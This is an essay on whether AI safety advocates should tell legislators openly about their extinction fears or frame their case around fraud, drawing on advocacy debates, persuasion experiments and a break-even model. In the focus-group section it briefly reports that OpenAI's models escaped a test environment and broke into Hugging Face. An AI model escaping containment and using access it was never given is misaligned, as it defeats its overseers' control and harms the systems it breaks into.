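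Leahy and Gabe reject moderation completely. They argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the speaker intends or feels. This is broader than the traditional definition of lying. They also think moderation fails as a strategy. They had often heard that they were a minority voice and that most AI safety people didn't want to halt the development of highly capable AI. On their account, many of those people privately agreed with them but had said nothing in public, which made it harder for anyone to speak plainly.

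That argument depends on the *Overton window*, the range of positions that people treat as respectable at a given time. Leahy and Gabe tell cautious advocates that "YOU ARE the Overton window." If fifty respected researchers each stay quiet because the other forty-nine do, they all face a penalty for speaking up that their own silence helps to create. A single advocate who speaks up bears most of the penalty and gets little of the benefit, so this is an argument for speaking out together. It is less useful to an advocate who has a meeting soon and can't coordinate with colleagues first.

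In reply, several people disputed the charge of lying. One compared the behavior to calling for fewer nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better. Another pointed out that people leave things out of every conversation, and asked exactly when someone becomes obliged to volunteer an opinion.

Another objection was that the silent experts may not have held the views attributed to them. One commenter put the chance of disaster at 35%, falling to 25% if the president ordered a pause in scaling up AI systems and to 5% if Congress created a good regulator with strong safety standards. Someone with those estimates would sincerely prefer the regulator to a simple pause, and it would be a mistake to accuse them of hiding their support for a pause. A lobbyist could make a similar mistake about an advocate who had changed her mind since writing her essay.

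Even a direct question may not settle what someone believes. At a US Senate hearing, Senator Peters asked Jason Matheny, then head of the research organization RAND, what risk human-like AI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know, and recommended safety standards, outside audits and oversight of where large amounts of computing power go. One commenter thought he had understated his concern. Another thought it was a stretch to call his answer a lie, and he may have been telling the truth.

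#### The 2026 exchange

The dispute resumed in 2026 on the social network X. Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. He criticized people in effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, for calculating how their statements would sound instead of reporting what they thought. He argued that a society works out what is going on partly because people blurt out their views or have agendas that others can easily understand. When many of the specialists on a subject visibly shade the truth for complicated reasons, he said, everyone else finds it harder to judge the danger. He added that advocates had often misjudged what the public would accept.

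The blogger Scott Alexander replied that the people under attack had mostly been open. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Alexander considered careful phrasing a normal way to take an audience's thinking into account. Readers had told him that his writing persuaded them to take AI risk seriously after MIRI's had put them off. He also wanted advocates to use a range of approaches, and objected to one group undermining the others.

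Bensinger answered that finding an alarming quotation is too low a standard. He wanted to know what impression a speaker's statements give on average, weighted by how prominently the speaker makes them. This is a useful test for the advocate. If she has mentioned extinction in one podcast and fraud in forty meetings, she can truthfully say that she never hid her view on extinction, but most of the legislators she met will not know it.

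Both men later withdrew or narrowed some of their claims about particular people. Another participant, who knew many of the funders' staff, said they had never pressed him to play down his concerns. The exchange therefore leaves some doubt about how common strategic framing is in AI safety. Its participants drew on personal acquaintance and a few quotations, and disagreed about what the same people believed.

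One argument for plain speech from the exchange doesn't depend on anyone's character. To benefit from shading her views, an advocate has to predict how her audience will react, how opponents will use what she said, and how others will respond to them. In 2020, activists used the slogan "Defund the Police" partly to make moderate reforms look reasonable. Opponents attached it to politicians who had never supported it, and it became a burden for the reforms too. The AI debate shifted mainly because the technology suddenly improved, after years of preparatory work by cautious advocates.

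The same argument allows an exception for small, well-defined audiences that give quick feedback, and a meeting with one legislator comes close to it. An advocate can see the legislator's face when she mentions extinction, and she may well predict his reaction better than a movement can predict the public's. If she doesn't mention it, she can't as easily predict how a lobbyist will use her silence two years later.

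Moderation also limits what an advocate can ask for. Fraud is a reason to test AI models, but no legislator would support an international agreement to slow AI development because of fraud. According to *The current bottleneck is political will*, one detailed plan for reducing the danger depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. A commenter on Alfour's essay argued similarly that information may be enough to get a politician's signature, but a domestic law that stops companies from making large sums requires persuading him of the underlying worry. An advocate who plans to ask for such a law will eventually have to disclose her motive, and by then the disclosure will be late.

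### Suspicion of advocates who are already open

Being open about a belief doesn't settle doubts about motives. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, says openly that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. *The past and future of AI safety*, published by From the New World, nevertheless argues that lawmakers were swayed by the center's "one-sided narratives," and points to its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy and to the wealthy donors behind the wider movement. Politico had already reported in 2023 on philanthropically funded staff who worked on AI in Congress. These suspicions concern who pays advocates and how they got access, which advocates don't address by saying they fear extinction.

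Others suspect nearly the opposite. Kayser-Bril (2026) wrote *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that AI executives exaggerate future dangers so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small and only the companies seem able to control the technology. He contrasts this with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more evidence of harm. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, but none of them observed it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed.

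The order of events fits his theory, but the president might instead have repeated the warning because many independent scientists had endorsed it. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the claim in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. But politicians have limited time for legislation, so talk of extinction could still push other subjects off their agenda even if the public stays just as worried about them.

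One critic thinks talk of extinction helps a rich movement restrict AI, while Kayser-Bril thinks it helps AI companies escape restriction. They can't both be right about the same advocate, but a legislator could hear either theory from a visitor he trusts. An advocate who discloses her fear would therefore do well to say who funds her and whether any of the money comes from AI companies. The bill may ease Kayser-Bril's suspicion, since a secret ally of AI companies would be unlikely to want a law that forces them to test their models, but it won't ease the suspicion that she is helping a rich movement restrict AI.

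These examples also weaken the assumption that disclosure leaves opponents with nothing to reveal. Once an advocate has disclosed what she believes, opponents can't surprise an audience with it, but they can still offer an explanation of why she says it. In the mock trials, confessing first stopped helping once opposing counsel called it a tactic, and Kayser-Bril makes much the same charge against executives who warn about their own products.

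### A fear that has become less strange

How much candor hurts advocates depends partly on how strange their fears sound, and that has been changing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on American focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The groups separated liberals from conservatives and men from women. Participants heard a script that moved from current problems such as jobs and privacy to catastrophic risks, and then to specific regulations.

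The July script cited warnings from Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, to support its claims about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the August round, details emerged about how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers replaced the executives' warnings with that story. They report that it had a "sizable persuasive effect," and that people stopped dismissing the later dangers as fearmongering.

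The evidence is suggestive at best. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part and didn't measure their trust in the speaker. The August script also differed in other ways. For example, the speaker admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have helped by itself. But an advocate can easily describe a concrete incident in a meeting, and it gives a legislator a reason for her fear that doesn't depend on his opinion of her.

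An advocate could compromise between candor and strategic framing by following the script's order. If she began with fraud and reached extinction ten minutes later, she would be choosing her order to persuade, but the legislator would still learn her main worry before she left, provided she said that extinction was her main worry. Otherwise, a legislator could hear about both risks and assume that she had come because of fraud. The script lacked such a statement, since it warned people about a danger without telling them what motivated its writers.

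Participants in the July round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate may therefore lose no support for her bill if she leaves out extinction, or if she mentions it to a listener who doesn't believe her, because he can like the bill for other reasons.

Outside AI safety groups, some campaigners now talk openly about the danger. Bello (2026), in *Mobilising against two existential threats*, calls for action against data centers because he sees both climate change and AI as threats to humanity's survival. He pairs a local target with an explicit fear, roughly the combination the message trials didn't test. The House of Lords debates also suggest that the subject has become respectable in at least some legislatures.

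This change is easy to exaggerate. Most focus group participants had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in until the researchers told them about it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls were already concerned about losing control of AI, while internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Many people tell pollsters they are worried but seldom think about it otherwise. A legislator may be like them, and so already familiar with the advocate's fear even if he is surprised to hear it in his office. Both large message trials took place before the break-in, so extinction messages might do somewhat better now.

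## How likely exposure must be before candor wins

An advocate who tells a legislator she fears extinction probably loses some of his trust immediately, but hiding her fear risks a larger loss later. She can compare the two choices if she can estimate his trust in her under each outcome. Let U be his trust if her motive stays hidden, D his trust if she discloses it at the start, and E his trust if someone else exposes it.

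If *p* is the chance of exposure, strategic framing gives her U with probability 1 − *p* and E with probability *p*. Her expected trust is

(1 − p)U + pE = U − p(U − E)

Candor gives her D whatever the lobbyist finds, so it is the better choice when

D > U − p(U − E)

which is the same as p(U − E) > U − D. Dividing both sides by U − E gives the break-even probability:

p* = (U − D) / (U − E)

Suppose, for illustration, that U is 60 on a 100-point scale, D is 55 and E is 40. Disclosure lowers the score by 5 points and exposure lowers it by 20, so p* = 5/20, or 25%. If the chance of exposure is 10%, strategic framing gives her an expected 58 points, more than the 55 from candor. If the chance is 40%, it gives her only 52.

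Of the 20 points lost through exposure, 5 come from the motive itself, which the legislator dislikes however he hears about it, and the other 15 come from hearing about it from somebody else. If *m* is the loss from the motive and *c* is the extra loss from concealing it, the formula for the break-even probability becomes p* = m/(m + c). An odder motive therefore raises that probability, and a more offensive concealment lowers it. Doubling both losses leaves it at 25%, although the advocate then has twice as much to lose.

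### Late exposure and harm to allies

In the basic formula, exposure reduces the benefit of the whole relationship from the first day. But the advocate may already have got much of what she wanted by the time the lobbyist finds her essay. If half the benefit arrives before exposure, she gets 60 for the first half and 40 for the second, an average of 50. Exposure then lowers her average by 10 points instead of 20, and the break-even probability rises to 5/10, or 50%.

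Exposure may also harm allied groups. Suppose three of them lose 5 points each, or 15 in total. The full cost of exposure is then 10 + 15 = 25 points, and the break-even probability falls to 5/25, or 20%. If *h* is the share of the benefit that arrives before exposure and *S* is the total loss to allies,

p* = (U − D) / [(1 − h)(U − E) + S]

Allies may also suffer when nobody exposes the advocate. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, one concern is that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty costlier for others. If her silence costs allies 2 points in every case, she and they gain only 3 points from hiding the motive, not 5. (Candor could harm allies too, if the legislator decides that everyone in the field is odd. That would raise the threshold.)

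| Invented case | Gain from hiding the motive | Cost of exposure | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Half the benefit arrives before exposure | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Exposure also costs allies 15 points | 5 | 25 | 20% |
| Silence also costs allies 2 points | 3 | 25 | 12% |

An advocate who counts only her own standing does better by being candid if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If she also counts the 15 points her allies would lose, that threshold drops to 20%. At a 35% chance of exposure, hiding her motive is therefore best for her, but candor is best for her and her allies combined. The evidence that distrust spreads between organizations is mixed, so the true loss to allies might be close to zero.

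The chance of exposure is even harder to estimate. For a secret shared by 300 people, Grimes's model gave a chance of exposure within ten years ranging from about 1% to 51%, which includes every threshold in the table.

### Break-even probabilities from real experiments

The formula divides one difference by another, so the units cancel and it works for ratings, dollars or percentages. The table applies it to experiments that measured all three outcomes, including two on donations to an invented charity.

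| Experiment | Unexposed | Disclosed | Exposed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI use by the CDC, trustworthiness | 5.62 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 2% |
| Kotowski, relational scenario | 58.9 | 57.9 | 50.3 | 12% |
| Charity, misuse by an employee | $107 | $100 | $67 | 18% |
| Charity, fraud by board members | $94 | $76 | $59 | 51% |
| Kotowski, interpersonal scenario | 66.7 | 44.2 | 53.2 | Candor never wins |
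| Kotowski, legal scenario | 47.8 | 44.7 | 46.4 | Candor never wins |
| Zablocki, men who agreed to a date | 60% | 70% | 50% | Candor always wins |

In the dating study, D exceeds U, so candor wins even when the probability of exposure is zero, and the formula gives a threshold of −100%. In two of Kotowski's scenarios, speakers did worse by confessing than by being exposed, so the threshold is above 100% and candor loses even when exposure is certain.

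These figures are much less precise than they look. The dating study was too small to establish any of its differences, and none of Kotowski's differences between disclosure and exposure was significant. Even in the largest study, the CDC experiment, disclosure could plausibly have lowered scores by up to 0.2 points, which would put the threshold at about 40%. The studies also measured different outcomes. Kotowski raises this objection to comparisons between earlier studies, which measured success by a date, a rating of persuasiveness or a guilty verdict.

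The experiments on AI use at work in *The transparency dilemma* ranked the three outcomes in the usual order: staying undetected was best, disclosure was second and exposure was worst. This puts the threshold for candor somewhere between a 0 and 100% chance of exposure. Narrowing that range requires knowing how large the losses from disclosure and exposure are.

### From these experiments to AI safety

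The people in these experiments were hiding misdeeds, illnesses or the use of software. An advocate's situation differs in several ways, each of which affects how much the motive hurts the advocate, how much concealing it does, or how likely exposure is.

#### A belief instead of a misdeed

Fearing extinction breaks no rule, so the legislator has nothing to forgive. Disclosing that fear should therefore hurt an advocate less than disclosing a criminal record would, which should lower the likelihood of exposure at which candor becomes the better choice. But the legislator may also think that people are entitled to keep their beliefs private. Being caught concealing the fear would then do less damage, which would raise that threshold.

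Beliefs can still put people off. In *Conspiracy Theories and Online Dating*, Green, Kamitz and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,603 people. Participants thought less of people whose dating profiles included right-wing conspiracy theories, and were more reluctant to start relationships with them. Implausible left-wing theories provoked stronger reactions than plausible ones. Fear of extinction from AI isn't a conspiracy theory, and leading AI scientists share it, but plausibility probably matters in the same way. If a legislator finds the idea absurd and the motive loses the advocate 15 points instead of 5, the threshold rises from 25% to 50%. If he finds it reasonable and the motive loses the advocate 1 point, the threshold is about 6%.

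Disclosing a fact first can help even when the fact isn't a misdeed. In *Stealing thunder from HIV*, Law asked 657 gay men to read two online profiles, one by an HIV-positive man called Alex and one by his friend. Among those who read Alex's profile first, his disclosure reduced the harm done by his HIV status, apparently by making him seem more honest and credible. The reading order may explain why Struthers and McMinn's account of Law's work reports no difference. It would help an advocate to reach the legislator before the lobbyist does.

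#### A public-spirited motive

The advocate doesn't profit from the bill, so disclosing her motive should hurt her persuasiveness less than it would hurt a salesman's, which favors candor. It is harder to predict whether exposure would also hurt her less if she hid the motive. People trust well-meaning deceivers to be kind but not to be truthful, and they may expect better of a campaigner than of a company.

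The legislator's own opinion of the bill probably matters too. PsyPost's *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective* describes an experiment in which Brazilians read an economist's praise for a new president's economic policy, and some also learned that the economist wanted a government job. Participants who agreed with him didn't mind his hidden agenda, while those who disagreed trusted him less. A legislator who already wants a fraud bill may overlook the advocate's motive, whether the advocate discloses it or someone else exposes it. Disclosure and exposure would then both do less harm, so the threshold might not move, but the choice would matter less.

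#### Officials met repeatedly

An advocate who works with the same legislator for many years is more likely to be exposed at some point, and exposure can damage more of her later meetings. Suppose the chance of exposure is 5% every year, trust never recovers, and exposure counts from the start of the year in which it happens. On average, she would spend 14% of a five-year relationship exposed, 24% of a ten-year one and 39% of a twenty-year one. With the invented values of 60, 55 and 40, candor wins when that share is above 25%. Strategic framing therefore wins over five years, barely wins over ten and loses over twenty.

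The assumption that trust never recovers is pessimistic, since people betrayed late in a repeated game largely went back to cooperating. Experienced officials may also expect visitors to choose their arguments, and so resent the concealment less. On the other hand, an official who sees the advocate's work for years may come to see her fear as a harmless peculiarity, which would make early candor less damaging.

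#### Opponents who call candor a tactic

In mock trials by Dolnik and colleagues, the benefit of confessing first disappeared once opposing counsel called it a tactic. *Weathering the crisis* found a similar limit for companies. Both results suggest that a candid advocate could end up with less than D.

In the worst case, the lobbyist who would have exposed a hidden motive always discredits a disclosed one, so candor never wins. If he attacks, the advocate ends up at 40 whether or not she disclosed her motive, and if he doesn't, she gets 55 by disclosing it and 60 by staying silent. If only half his attacks on a candid advocate succeed, candor wins when the chance that he attacks is above 40%.

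She can make his accusation less believable by telling everyone the same thing. If she has told both friendly and hostile legislators about her fear and published it on her website, he will have trouble persuading anyone that she invented it for one meeting.

#### Arguments held in public

AI safety advocates use public forums to discuss how to frame their message. In *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter wrote that politics requires some deception, or at least complicity with bias, and advised people doing political outreach to read the forum but never comment under their real names. A lobbyist could show that comment to a legislator without needing a leak, and it might make the legislator suspicious even of advocates who have always been candid.

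Open discussion makes exposure more likely. It also makes exposure more damaging, because the record can show both the motive and a choice to hide it. But a legislator who has seen the forums may give the advocate less credit for volunteering information the legislator could have looked up. Kotowski observed that in earlier experiments confession had typically helped less when the audience knew that someone else could reveal the information, although he found no significant effect in his own test.

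If an advocate has a signed essay online and expects to advise the same committee for years, the ease of discovering her motive and the repeated meetings probably outweigh the reasons to stay silent. These factors would matter much less to someone who is writing a single opinion piece and has never published anything about extinction.

### From lost trust to lost influence

Trust is useful to an advocate mainly because it helps her influence what officials do. If influence falls steadily as trust falls, the break-even probability is the same for influence as for trust. But a legislator may refuse to meet anyone he trusts below some cutoff. If the cutoff is 45, the advocate keeps her access if she is candid (55) or hides her motive successfully (60), and loses it if she is exposed (40). Candor is then better at any chance of exposure. If the cutoff is 57, she loses access by being candid,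 so hiding her motive is better unless exposure is certain.

Credibility has a moderate effect on opinions. According to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues found that immediately after a message, credible sources had changed attitudes more than less credible ones had, by 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations depending on the statistical model. The effect also depended on how much people already knew and how strong their existing attitudes were.

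An advocate would probably lose less influence than that, because exposure may not turn a highly credible speaker into a discredited one. In the CDC experiment, exposure lowered trustworthiness by about 0.35 standard deviations. Suppose the credible and less credible sources in Kumkale's studies differed by 1.5 standard deviations in perceived credibility (an invented figure), and that attitudes change in proportion to credibility. The exposed advocate would then lose about 0.09 standard deviations of persuasive effect, which is small for one meeting but could matter across hundreds.

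Opinions don't always lead to action. *How Effective Are Credible Sources in Changing Behavior?* (2026), a meta-analysis in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, separates the effect of credible sources on behavior from their effect on attitudes. It also examines the contexts in which credible sources are most effective. But even a strong general effect wouldn't be enough to predict how a legislator would vote after learning that one of several people urging a bill had hidden her motive, because his party and constituents also influence his vote.

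Source credibility may matter more for some speakers than others. In *Promoting Social Distancing and COVID-19 Vaccine Intentions to Mothers*, researchers randomly assigned mothers to social media messages from a government agency, news media or other parents. Mothers who considered their assigned source credible at the start reported more social distancing nine weeks later, but this association was much weaker when the source was other parents. An advocate who speaks as an expert is more like the agency than a fellow parent, so her influence may depend a good deal on trust. But the researchers did not randomize how credible mothers found their source, and mothers already inclined to follow health advice may have rated official sources more highly.

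### Three policies for a meeting

An advocate doesn't have to choose between talking only about extinction and never mentioning it. She could follow one of three policies:

- She leads with extinction and presents the bill as a response to it.
- She talks about fraud and hides her fear of extinction.
- She leads with fraud but says openly that extinction is her larger worry.

The first policy makes the advocate's motive clear and prepares the legislator for larger requests, such as an international agreement to slow AI development. Alfour argues in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* that most AI policy organizations worry too much about respectability because they think the main obstacle is persuading officials, when most officials haven't heard of the danger. The success of ControlAI's briefings partly supports him. But an advocate who follows this policy spends most of her meeting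 on the subject that did worst in both large trials of messages about AI.

Hiding the fear is most attractive when exposure is unlikely, the legislator would find the fear absurd, and the advocate doesn't expect to see him again. Hiding it also leaves him less informed about a danger that she considers more important than the bill. The break-even formula omits that harm and any objection to misleading him.

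Under the third policy, she might say, "My biggest worry about AI is that it could cause human extinction. Many people doubt that, and I think this bill is worth passing for fraud alone." She can then spend the rest of the meeting on fraud. One person in the debate about AI advocacy similarly describes being tempted to mention existential risk briefly and then move to the nearest true concern, such as misuse by terrorists.

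This policy probably offers the best balance for an advocate who wants a modest bill from an official she expects to meet again. It would leave the lobbyist little to expose and let the advocate keep her most persuasive material. Giving two reasons also worked for the companies in Terwel's small experiment on carbon storage, but no experiment appears to have compared these three policies for AI safety.

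An advocate can also use the third policy as an excuse. If she mumbles a sentence about her motive on her way out the door, she can say she disclosed it, but the legislator may not remember it. The post *Deep honesty* distinguishes explaining what you actually believe from trying to persuade people, and argues that explaining your beliefs can build deeper trust than a shallower honesty, despite some risks. By that standard, she should say the sentence early and give him time to ask about it.

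*Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re*, a comment on talking to officials in Washington, suggests that advocates start with the existential stakes, in terms the official can understand. They would then explain how their proposals fit the official's more immediate concerns, and listen to the official's opinions without treating it as their job to convince. The commenter admits having very little experience with such conversations, but expects that hiding one's intentions would eventually backfire.

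How much emotion to show is a separate choice. *When "In Your Face" Is Not Out of Place*, which describes experiments on when people reveal that they have a same-sex partner, cites earlier research suggesting that strangers may find intimate information inappropriate if it comes early. The experimenters therefore had the person mention the partner while discussing a relevant topic. An advocate could likewise mention her fear while explaining why she wants AI models tested, instead of opening the meeting with her sleepless nights.

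### The onion test

Advocates can use the onion test to check whether they have disclosed enough. In Messinger and Critch's version, each layer of what a person shows may hide the next, but may not mislead people about it. Some advocates use a stricter version, in which nobody who later learned everything a person thinks should be surprised.

In Messinger and Critch's examples, someone who says they usually keep their health information private passes if they turn out to have gout and diabetes, but fails if they turn out to run a cocaine dealership, because nothing in the outer layer suggested a secret of that kind. A person who asks to take notes on a conversation also fails if they use the notes to mock the speaker in a group chat. They could have passed by saying they wanted to share unfiltered thoughts with colleagues.

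The advocate who talks only about fraud fails the stricter version if the legislator would be surprised to learn that she fears extinction. Saying that she has "larger worries" might pass the original version, but he could think she means unemployment and still be surprised to learn that she means extinction. Saying "My larger worry is extinction" would pass on that point. If she also wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI, she should mention that too, since he might not guess it from a bill about testing.

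In terms of the formula, passing the test should remove most of the penalty for concealment, because the legislator learns little from exposure that he didn't already expect. It doesn't remove the penalty for the motive itself, since he can fully expect the advocate's views and still think them foolish.

Whether a person passes depends on what others expect. Messinger and Critch say that if mocking group chats were normal, nobody would need to warn people about them. An advocate could excuse herself by deciding that every legislator expects hidden motives. Messinger and Critch mention the illusion of transparency, people's tendency to overestimate how well others can read their thoughts, as a danger here. She could check by asking a former legislative aide what impression her usual presentation gives.

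The test has other difficulties. Messinger thinks refusing to confirm or deny something may sometimes not be enough, and that focusing on integrity can reveal the existence of secrets one doesn't want to reveal. When a commenter asked how the test applies to dangerous information, someone suggested saying that one won't share things that would be bad for the world. A critic found such phrases patronizing and pointed out that they don't tell the listener what kind of thing is hidden. "I have concerns I can't discuss" could worry a legislator more than a plain statement about extinction.

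### Advocates who have already moderated

An advocate who has already had several meetings about fraud can no longer disclose her motive at the start. She has to choose between telling the legislator now and hoping that nobody else does. If L is his trust after late disclosure, telling him is better when the remaining chance of exposure is above

(U − L) / (U − E)

Suppose L is 48, with U and E still 60 and 40. The threshold is 12/20, or 60%, compared with 25% for an advocate who hasn't yet met him. If late disclosure loses more trust than early disclosure, an advocate who has already moderated has less to gain from becoming candid, at least in trust.

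There is little direct evidence about L. Advertising research on late sponsorship labels would put L close to E, but experiments on confession suggest that a speaker who volunteers the fact late still does better than one who is exposed by someone else. Since L probably lies between D and E, the advocate should disclose her motive before the legislator repeats her account at a hearing or otherwise relies on it.

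The advocate may be able to raise L by saying why she is telling him, which helped the politician in the experiment by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues. If it's true, she could say she realized after their last meeting that he might think fraud was her main reason for coming, and that he should know it wasn't before he sponsors the bill. If this raised L from 48 to 52, the threshold would fall from 60% to 40%.

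Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also point out that confessing differs from apologizing, since a speaker can reveal a fact without expressing remorse. This helps the advocate because apologies for dishonesty work poorly. If she only left out extinction, she can state her motive and answer his questions. If she gave him a misleading answer when he asked what worried her most, she should correct that specific answer, since admitting something else is unlikely to remove the false impression.

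In meetings with new officials, she can follow the third policy from the start. But if her organization publishes a frank statement about extinction, officials she met earlier may read it and reinterpret what she told them, as critics did with ControlAI's deepfakes campaign. She should call those officials before the statement appears, so they hear about her motive from her.
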